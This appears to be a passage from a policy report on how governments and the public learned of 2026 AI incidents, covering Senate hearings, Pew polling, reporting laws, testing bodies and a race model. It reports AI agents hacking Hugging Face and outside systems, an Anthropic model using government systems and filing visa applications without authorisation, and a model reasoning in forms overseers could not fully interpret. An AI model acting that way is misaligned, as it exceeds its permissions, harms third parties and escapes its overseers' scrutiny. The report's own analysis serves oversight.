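The outside review revived the story at the end of August. Platformer wrote that the circumstances of the attack had "roared back to life". On 9 September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation, citing "new, disturbing evidence" (Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Other senators were making separate inquiries (ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach*, 2026). Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September, with an hour set aside for three speakers, including Cotra and AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton (The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*).

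Insiders' warnings added to the effect of the incidents. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic became news in the same month, and *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reported that Hawley used recent warnings about existential risk to support the inquiry. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. Grace's essay helps to explain why resignations matter. She thought a statement of concern from Stephen Hawking was more like a fire alarm than a technical advance such as AlphaGo (the program that mastered the board game Go) was, because a respected person had taken responsibility for judging the danger. An employee who gives up a well-paid job takes on a similar responsibility.

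The Senate held its "Rogue AI" hearing on 30 September, 71 days after OpenAI revealed its role. That is fast for a legislature, but AI's time horizon would have grown by more than half in that time at METR's November pace.

Hawley said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had declined to appear. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that many incidents never become public. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told the senators, "These are our warning shots." Daniel Kokotajlo, who once worked on forecasting at OpenAI, warned in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) that companies that automate AI research could have groups of agents hundreds of times larger than the group that attacked Hugging Face.

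One exchange fits Yudkowsky's argument particularly well. Senator Ruben Gallego asked how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a form people could no longer clearly interpret. Hobbhahn replied, "Minus 12 months." Researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English, in ways they could not fully understand. Gallego still thought of this as a future sign of danger a year after it had appeared.

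The hearing also shows where Yudkowsky was too pessimistic. Witnesses told senators that AI might soon automate its own development, and senators of both parties discussed it seriously, so nobody had to fear looking foolish for raising the subject. But they didn't agree on what to do. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) noted that Hawley's call for new rules put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, and several senators feared falling behind China. Everyone knows to leave the building when a fire alarm rings, but even people who accept that something is wrong with AI have no agreed response.

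Yudkowsky also allowed for a late change of mood, writing that the signs might become blatant shortly before the end. The openness of 2026 therefore refutes the strongest version of the claim, but it does not show that the change came in time.

*AI Fire Alarm Scenarios* was partly right about blame. Hawley focused on the company and said that developers should pay for damage their AI causes. The legal group LASST sued OpenAI the day before the hearing, and OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit". But blaming the company didn't distract people from AI itself, since the hearing also covered self-improving AI and deception by models.

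### What the polls can show

Politicians' reactions do not measure public opinion. The Center for AI Safety wrote in August that the incidents had alarmed both Congress and the wider public, but its examples came from Congress. The public did have opportunities to hear about the attack. *Rogue AI!* (Jones, 2026), a cartoonist's account of the hearing, links to coverage from outlets as politically different as Vox, Fox News and the Daily Wire.

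A change in opinion is easiest to detect when a pollster repeats the same question. Since 2021, Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has repeatedly asked US adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both.

| Pew survey | Adults surveyed | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 10,260 | 37% |
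| December 2022 | 11,004 | 38% |
| July–August 2023 | 11,201 | 52% |
| June 2025 | 5,023 | 50% |

The large rise in concern came in the months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. No AI disaster caused it, but people could use ChatGPT themselves and the news covered it heavily. This favours Grace's view that concern can grow without an alarm, although we can't tell from the question whether people were worried about job losses, cheating in schools or loss of control of AI.

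People can hear more about AI without becoming more worried about it. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults who had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 47% in 2025. Concern rose sharply early in that period and then levelled off.

These figures are a baseline from before the 2026 incidents, so they can't show what the incidents changed. Measuring that would require a later survey with the same wording and a large enough sample. With 1,000 respondents per survey and results near 50%, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points for each survey and 4.4 points for the difference between them, so a real rise from 50% to 53% could easily look like chance. With 5,000 respondents per survey, the margin for the difference falls to about 2 points.

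Somebody can tell a pollster that AI worries them and still vote entirely on prices or immigration. To measure how high a priority AI is for people, a pollster has to ask them to name the country's most important problem without prompting, or to rank AI against other issues. Legislators have more reason to care about these answers than about general concern, because the answers indicate whether a vote on AI could lose them their seats.

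### How attention rises and fades

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle". At first, only specialists care about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, who are confident that the problem can be solved. As people gradually learn how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up, their interest declines and attention moves to another issue. Downs thought that the organisations and programmes created at the height of public interest often survive the decline.

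The 2026 incidents fit the early stages well. Specialists such as METR had described the danger in May, and the attack brought it to a much wider audience in July. By the September hearing, senators were already discussing the drawbacks of responding. Gary Peters, a Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", because slowing down might give China an advantage.

Thomas Birkland's *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. The Hugging Face attack meets these conditions reasonably well. A doubling of AI's time horizon meets hardly any of them, since it is neither sudden nor rare and has no obvious victims.

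Birkland also found that an event has more influence when organised groups are ready to use it. Such groups already existed in 2026. Advocacy coalitions wrote to the White House and Congress asking for a federal investigation, and METR and Apollo Research supplied witnesses who could explain what had happened. The day before the hearing, Amos Toh published a plan for the government's inquiry, *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (2026).

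Later disclosures mattered so much because they renewed attention that would otherwise have faded. If, for illustration, attention to a piece of news halved every two weeks, only about 3% of the attention from OpenAI's July disclosure would have remained by 30 September. But if an equally striking disclosure arrived every two weeks, total attention would settle between one and two times the peak of a single story. New revelations came at about that rate from July to September, including Anthropic's review, the British report, OpenAI's account of the earlier cooperation, the outside review and the wiki.

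The slow release of information may have drawn more public attention than full disclosure in July would have. Because of it, nobody can tell how long one incident would have held people's interest.

Political attention lasted into December. On 14 October, two senators, a Democrat and a Republican, were still pressing the Trump administration for federal safety standards and independent testing (Johnson 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). METR's assessment of Anthropic and the reports of employees' fears about unreleased models followed in November. By 4 December, according to Transformer, members of Congress had made three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which was yet law.

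By then the discussion had moved from a single attack to the speed of AI development. This shift is a sign of lasting concern among politicians and specialists, but much of that concern still depended on fresh news from the companies. Five months is also too short to rule out the decline Downs described. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reported in September that people close to the negotiations saw only one realistic chance of passing an AI safety bill before the November elections, but no such bill passed in time.

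## What governments can see

Congress learned most of what it knew about AI in 2026 from the companies, outside researchers and the press. Whittlestone and Clark (2021) had argued in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* that governments should collect this information themselves. (Jack Clark works at Anthropic.) Governments mostly convened experts when a problem came up, which Whittlestone and Clark thought was too slow.

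Whittlestone and Clark proposed both measurement, or gathering information that reduces uncertainty, and monitoring, or repeating the measurement to reveal changes. One of their examples was a 2019 study in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found that many worked better for some demographic groups than for others. They wanted governments to run such tests continuously and to keep the core of the work in-house, so that the state would employ people who understood the technology.

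They predicted that if governments did nothing, the gap between what companies and governments knew would grow, new AI products would surprise policymakers, and lawmakers would respond with hurried, uninformed laws. They also expected companies to fund measurement that served commercial interests. The first two predictions look right, but Congress has been slow rather than hurried. The prediction about funding is harder to judge. Private organisations do much of the public measurement, but METR, for example, accepted no compensation from Anthropic for its study other than free use of the company's models.

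Under Whittlestone and Clark's 2021 plan, governments would have monitored only what an ordinary customer could buy, and a footnote ruled out "privileged access to internal IP". A government following it would now have excellent data on public models but very little on the stronger ones inside the companies. Whittlestone and Clark did acknowledge that security monitoring might involve companies sharing confidential information about emerging threats. Officials now depend on that kind of sharing, and only some of it is compulsory.

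### What the law makes companies report

The main reporting laws are in California, New York and the European Union.

| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline after learning of an incident | Internal models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Covered; large developers also summarise the risks of internal use, normally every three months |
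| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Broadly as in California |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | The European Commission's AI Office | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | Partly covered; most duties depend on the model being on the EU market |

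California's quarterly summaries are the closest thing in US law to a regular official view of internal models. They summarize the developer's own assessment, and the state doesn't test the models. At METR's November pace, a three-month-old summary understates capability by a factor of about 1.8.

The public sees less than the state does. Developers must publish their safety policies and a report on each new frontier model they release, but California exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from its public records law. From 2027, the emergency office will publish an annual report on incidents that leaves out the companies' names.

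SB 53's definition of an incident also limits what California learns. Most of its categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. An attack as alarming as the one on Hugging Face could therefore fall outside the definition.

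The deadlines start only when the company discovers the incident, so a company that never searches its records will have little to report. New York's 72-hour deadline would come 12 days sooner than California's, but OpenAI took more than two months to discover what its agents were doing.

The EU can learn that a model exists before the public does. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the computing threshold, which can happen before training ends. Companies that follow the code of practice also send the AI Office a report on each model's risks when they put it on the market. But the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. The Act's preamble suggests that a model used only for internal processes may not count as on the market. Most of these duties might therefore not apply to a model like Anthropic's Model 2, which staff used heavily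 but the company didn't plan to release.

### Employees who report

Employees can tell officials what a company leaves out. SB 53 forbids retaliation against staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a reasonable belief that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or that it has broken the law. Large developers must also give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

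California's law protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. It doesn't cover reports to journalists or to evaluators such as METR, although other employment laws might protect someone who speaks to them. Communication with METR was part of the dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers. The law also doesn't protect an engineer who notices something alarming but whose job doesn't involve managing such risks.

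*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, lists whistleblower protection and mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles as a minimum. It warns that without these measures, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. No US law requires all of them. State laws deal mainly with incidents and risk assessments, so a company can discover a striking new ability in a model without having to report it.

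### The federal government's voluntary system

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies training models with more than 10^26 operations to report their plans, security measures and safety-test results to the Commerce Department. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes how the Trump administration at first placed relatively few restrictions on AI companies, then issued two directives in June 2026 that were more cautious.

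One of them, Executive Order 14409, set up a way for the government to examine models before release. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies design a classified test of AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks and decide what level of ability a model must reach to qualify. A developer can ask whether a model under development reaches that level. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects US secrets and intercepts foreign communications, decides. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.

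A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. At the November pace, AI's time horizon grows by about a fifth in 30 days and about three quarters in 90. The longer period would therefore have delayed the most capable models more, but it would also have given testers three times as long to find problems.

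The order says that nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing or approval, so a developer can decline to take part. Even full participation would leave gaps, because the 30 days come before a planned release and so never begin for a model the company keeps to itself. The test also measures only cyber abilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at AI research might not qualify.

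The White House finished its AI framework by the 1 August deadline but did not publish it. The tests and thresholds are classified, while the framework itself is unclassified but still secret, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. Some details emerged after a meeting with companies on 4 August, including an exemption for lower-cost open models, which anyone can download (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Lawmakers criticised the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*).

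In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish its framework for testing AI models. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) noted that smaller and open-source developers had mostly been left out of the preview. The framework was still secret on 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

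Keeping the tests and thresholds secret makes them harder for companies to game. But the White House could disclose which companies take part, how long each review lasts and what happens after a bad result without revealing any test questions. Because this procedure was secret too, the three companies that reviewed the draft knew more about federal oversight than the public did, and the public had no way to judge whether the system worked.

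### When reporting became "not optional"

On 29 September, the White House announced another executive order and an accord with industry. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The accord is also voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed it and that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

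The administration's tone changed ten days later, after Anthropic told the government that its models had used government and other systems without authorisation. In response, the leaders of a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that AI companies must disclose incidents immediately and that this was "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) notes that the statement did not explain how the government would enforce this or what the penalties would be.

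The United States therefore has a federal demand for incident reports but no federal law that clearly requires them. The demand may still work, because companies want federal contracts and good relations with the White House, and few would want to be the first to refuse. But companies can't look up which incidents count or when reports are due, and the next administration could easily drop the demand.

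Officials can have evidence of an AI incident without recognising it. According to Curi and colleagues, a model that Anthropic was testing submitted one visa application through the State Department's public website in May and 19 more in August. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and contacted the department on 8 October. By then the department had held the first application for about five months, apparently without knowing that an AI had sent it. It had not processed any of the applications, and nobody had hacked its systems.

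The task force began work in mid-October with a 120-day deadline, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). That is slightly longer than AI's time horizon takes to double.

### The testing bodies

Officials can learn more from testing a model than from reading its developer's report. Britain has the better-funded public testing body, the AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It tests models before and after release for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, often including versions the public can't use. The institute has no legal power to demand a model, so it relies on agreements with developers for access. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 mainly described trends across the more than 30 models tested, so British officials can know more about a particular model than the report's readers do.

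The US counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in spring 2026, adding to renegotiated agreements with earlier partners, according to Executive Gov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*.

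ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from 8 November, reports that CAISSI's director lost the job within days of being hired in April and that the successor resigned after a few months. The head of CAISSI's parent institute was running it temporarily. CAISSI had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. In August, Congress began asking why.

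Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. Timing experts on 30 month-long tasks would take 15,000 hours of skilled work. At a plausible assumed rate of $150 an hour, that would cost $2.25 million, more than a fifth of the annual budget, before any model was tested.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISSI staff to report to it informally. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a similar report from The Information in October that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage CAISSI.

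Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more influence and money. Both could happen. Warnings would reach the president faster, but the public and Congress would be less likely to see them, especially now that CAISSI no longer publishes its results. ABC News contrasts this with car safety, where government researchers crash-test cars and publish the data.

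### Who knew about the cryptographic weaknesses

The US government learned of one important discovery before the public did. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both had already told the government. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods.

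| Group | What it learned | When |
|---|---|---|
| Some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI | The weaknesses and how to find them | Before the government; exact date not public |
| US officials | That the companies had found weaknesses | Before the public; exact date not public |
| Britain's cybersecurity agency | Enough to confirm that the discovery was new and valid | After a US briefing, by early December |
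| Operators of the most sensitive US networks | That they should "immediately accelerate" their switch to newer encryption | 2 December, from the NSA |
| The public | That weaknesses exist, with no algorithm named | 5 December |

The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat and did not affect the newer US standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Britain's agency also saw no immediate threat, according to The Record. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, but Bitcoin's price fell sharply.

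Telling the government first was sensible. Security researchers usually warn the people who can fix a flaw before announcing it, because attackers read announcements too. The joint statement also showed that a company can reveal a new ability without explaining how to use it. The public learned that unreleased models can find new weaknesses in cryptography, which is useful for judging AI progress, without attackers learning where to look for them.

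Yet none of the reporting laws clearly required the companies to tell anyone. Finding a weakness in a test doesn't injure anyone, so it doesn't fit California's main categories of incident. A company might include it in a summary of internal risks, but possibly months later and only if it thought the finding was relevant. Most of the EU's duties wouldn't apply until the model was on the market. The federal framework covers cyber abilities, but it is voluntary. Officials found out because two companies chose to tell them, and a third company with the same result could lawfully have kept quiet for some time.

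The case also shows why the public shouldn't assume officials will pass on what they learn. The NSA defends American networks but also breaks foreign codes, so it has a reason to keep some weaknesses secret. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies announced no pause in their statement, though they had restricted access to the findings. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies.

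### Can legislators understand what they see?

Good information is of little use to legislators who can't interpret it. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) calls on Congress to rebuild the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave lawmakers independent analysis of subjects from acid rain to polygraph tests. Congress set up the office in 1974 and closed it in 1995, when Newt Gingrich was Speaker of the House.

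The largest technology companies have many lobbyists who can explain AI to Congress in place of the Office of Technology Assessment. According to Moran, six of these companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members, or about 360. The office had roughly 140 staff when it closed. Moran, who writes for a group that campaigns against corporate influence, calls the office "a resounding success", but its critics in 1995 complained that its studies often arrived too late. Delays would be a bigger problem with AI, because the time horizons of the available models would grow about thirtyfold during an 18-month study.

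Congress already gets help from the Congressional Research Service, which writes briefings, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government and expanded its science and technology work in 2019. A new office could be useful if it kept a permanent staff who answered members' questions within days and updated their work as new models appeared. This would resemble the continuous monitoring that Whittlestone and Clark proposed, except that Congress would run it instead of the executive branch.

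Officials might also understand AI better if they used it themselves. Outsiders can't easily find out whether they do, because agencies' public inventories of AI uses have been incomplete and leave out defence and intelligence. In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) looked for traces of AI writing in published government documents. They compare this method to the one the economist Armen Alchian used in 1954, when he worked out from public share prices that the new hydrogen bomb used lithium.

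The study covered 3,068 documents from four American and six Chinese sources, with 2021 as the baseline, before AI writing tools were widespread. Pangram, a commercial detector, divided each document into sections and estimated what fraction was AI-generated. The average fraction was close to zero everywhere in 2021. By early 2026 it was 5% for the American sources and 7% for the Chinese ones, and four of the ten sources showed a statistically significant increase.

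The two countries differed in where the AI writing appeared. In China, two of the highest scores came from bodies close to AI policy: the internet regulator (13%) and the science ministry (11%). In the United States, the highest came from an army journal (10%) and news from a defence research agency (8%). Atkinson and O'Bryan found no sign of AI writing in publications from the White House science office or in AI-related documents in the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its rules.

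The 2026 sample from the White House science office contained only five documents, too few to show that the office doesn't use AI. If one in ten of its documents contained AI writing, there would be a 59% chance that none of the five did (0.9⁵). Detectors also make mistakes, and people can use AI for research or summaries without leaving any trace in the final text. Pangram's maker helped fund the study, and there is little independent evidence of how well the detector works in Chinese.

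Even a perfect detector would show only whether officials write with AI. An official who uses a chatbot to tidy up a press release may not know that an agent can do a week's worth of programming, and probably has no access to models that developers have not released.

### What the proposed laws would add

Three proposals in Congress would give the federal government a clearer view of AI progress. According to Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how early officials would see a model.

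The revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, but its evaluations would produce official evidence that the government now gets only from willing companies. After the Hugging Face attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed for a committee to take up the bill in September with new language on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

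Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. Developers could no longer decline to be examined, which the June executive order allows. But a company could still use a model internally for months before getting approval, and it would not need approval for a model it never releases.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has a narrower proposal aimed at that gap. Its framework would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). This could give officials evidence that AI R&D is accelerating before the effects show up in public models. The framework would need precise definitions, though, so that officials could compare figures across companies, such as Anthropic's figure of 26% of research "led" by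 Claude.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would go furthest by placing government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see internal models and ask staff about unreported results. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. The evaluators would need enough expertise to understand what they saw, and CAISSI's current budget wouldn't pay for many of them.

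The draft would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to others, which gives companies a reason to prevent incidents but also a reason not to look for them. The Super Intelligence Force has reportedly urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, though the details need caution because the source, Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, is on a software company's news page. Similarly, American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, and regulators learn about near misses they would otherwise not hear of. Congress could combine the two approaches by protecting companies from fines over incidents they report while still letting victims sue for damages.

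Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law. At the pace METR reported in November, AI's time horizon would double about five times before the evaluators began work.

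## How competition shapes disclosure and response

A company or government that sees a danger may still speed up because it fears what a rival will do if it stops. On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a global pause, and it kept building more capable models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies' problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Every company might prefer that all slow down, but each does better by continuing, whatever the others do.

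### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competitors would give up in such a race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

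A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity". A team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1. The larger µ is, the more capability matters compared with risk-taking, so a team gains little by taking more risk when µ is large.

When µ and e both equal 1 and neither of two teams knows its own capability or its rival's, they choose the same level of safety, s, and each wins half the time. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε. Winning is worth s, so the team gains ε · s. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely by ε, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain and loss are equal when s is 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50%.

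If both teams know that their capabilities are 0.7 and 0.6, the weaker team would cut its precautions almost to zero for any chance of winning, since it has nothing to lose. It would then score nearly 0.6, so the stronger team can stay ahead only by lowering its safety level to 0.1. The stronger team wins, with a 90% chance of disaster. With e at 1, the leader's safety level always equals its lead. Two capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1 differ by a third on average, so the average chance of disaster is 67%.

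The next table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to two teams under different conditions.

| Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (µ) | Disaster if nobody knows any capability | Disaster if each team knows only its own | Disaster if everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row of the table, the race is safest when teams don't know where they stand, because they can't tell when cutting corners would decide the outcome. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut corners, and so does a leader that can see a rival close behind.

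Openness is still safer than private knowledge in the last row, where the teams are less hostile. The weaker team benefits somewhat from a rival's success, so it won't cut its own safety as far, and the leader's safety becomes its lead divided by e. A leader that knows it is 0.5 ahead can therefore take full precautions. If it knew only its own capability, it could never be sure that this was safe.

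More competitors usually make matters worse. With five teams instead of two, the 50% in the first row rises to 80%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggested encouraging teams to merge, as well as building trust between them.

The model leaves out a great deal. It has one finish line and one choice of safety, and all teams are equally hostile to each other. In *AI arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, one reader wanted to add a government regulator. Another point raised was that developers have practical reasons to be careful, since an AI has to be safe in some respects to be useful.

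The model's most important omission for the question of warning is uncertainty about the danger itself. The teams already know exactly how risky each cut in safety is, and the information that makes them reckless is about capability. If real companies underestimate the risk, better evidence about it could make them more careful. The result also concerns what rivals learn, so it gives no reason to withhold information from a regulator who keeps it confidential.

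Governments often learn about a danger from the same disclosure that shows competitors what is possible. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic revealed that Mythos had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades.

### What companies gain by talking and by keeping quiet

Companies that need money have good reason to advertise how powerful their technology is. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares in September, and *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) noted that the company was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. In the same document, Anthropic warned that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies have to tell investors about serious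 risks, so the warning may be partly a legal precaution, but it also describes an extraordinarily powerful product.

Companies have just as much reason to hide how they achieved their results. Cotra (2026) described in *Total research transparency would be nice* how this affected METR's May report on four developers. METR could ask only questions with an obvious connection to the risk of misaligned AI. It couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail, though the answer might have revealed problems nobody had thought of. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the replies. For months, only a small group within METR could see and discuss everything, because the companies could still redact what they had shared.

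Releasing a model publicly can also expose secrets to rivals, who can train their own models on its outputs, a practice called distillation. Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's call for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation "operations". A company worried about this has one more reason to keep its best model internal, which also keeps outside testers from examining it.

Public claims about AI therefore tend to be both inflated and incomplete. A company may exaggerate what its model can do and leave out how it behaved in training. Bad news often comes from outside the company. According to Basu, The New York Times revealed on 29 September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An official who discounts a company's claims will correct for the exaggeration but still won't know what the company left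 out.

### Are the warnings marketing?

Some sceptics think the warnings are part of the companies' marketing, or an attempt to get favourable rules. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggested that the companies may want regulation to "cement their market position and block new competitors". Karpf accepted that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, and that Amodei's concern might be genuine. But Anthropic was winning that race, and Karpf didn't think Amodei, its chief executive, should decide how fast everyone goes.

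David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, had a simpler objection, that the companies can slow down without asking Washington if they believe they should. Bolt (2026) reported this in September in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*.

In the race model, a team that becomes more careful on its own may only help a less careful team win, so a company can sincerely want a rule for everybody and still refuse to stop alone. Companies that agreed among themselves to slow down could also break competition law. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. The theory that companies' warnings are marketing also doesn't explain why employees resigned from well-paid jobs to give the same warning.

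Sacks is right that companies can do some things alone. They could publish far more of their safety tests, and OpenAI held back Astra's release in August without any law requiring it.

Examining the proposed rules is probably more useful than examining the motives behind them. A rule that froze every company at its current level would benefit the leader. So would an approval process too expensive for small developers, although a law can exempt them, as SB 53 does from some duties through a revenue threshold. A compulsory wait before a company uses its strongest model to build the next one would affect the leader first, so the leader's support for such a rule is harder to explain as self-interest.

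### The United States and China

Governments face a similar problem. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) opposed a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In the race model, a government that thinks this way has an enmity close to 1.

The United States has tried to keep its lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips. It tightened the restrictions again in November, just before the US and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster said the new rule covers data centres outside China that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese developers had used such centres to run Nvidia chips without importing them. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot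 expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely.

Export controls could make a disaster less likely by widening the leader's lead, which lets it be more careful, but they may also make the two countries more hostile to each other. In an illustrative case with open information, a leader that is 0.2 ahead with an enmity of 0.5 can maintain a safety level of 0.4. If controls widen the lead to 0.3 but raise enmity to 0.75, the safety level is still 0.4. The benefit also depends on the leader using its advantage for safety. OpenAI wouldn't feel it could slow down, even with a two-year lead over China, if Anthropic were a few weeks behind.

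Sputnik is the standard example of visible progress that led a rival to speed up. The Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite on 4 October 1957, and amateurs around the world picked up its radio signal. Within a year, the United States had created NASA and the military research agency now called DARPA, and had passed a law to fund science education. American politicians also warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor. In 1961, satellite photographs helped to show that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than they had feared and that the United States was well ahead, but an American missile build-up was already under way.

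The investor Kai-Fu Lee called the victories of the Go program AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment". In July 2017, two months after AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked player, who was Chinese, China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, though it had presumably begun preparing the plan before the match. In January 2025, the American investor Marc Andreessen made the same comparison about a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

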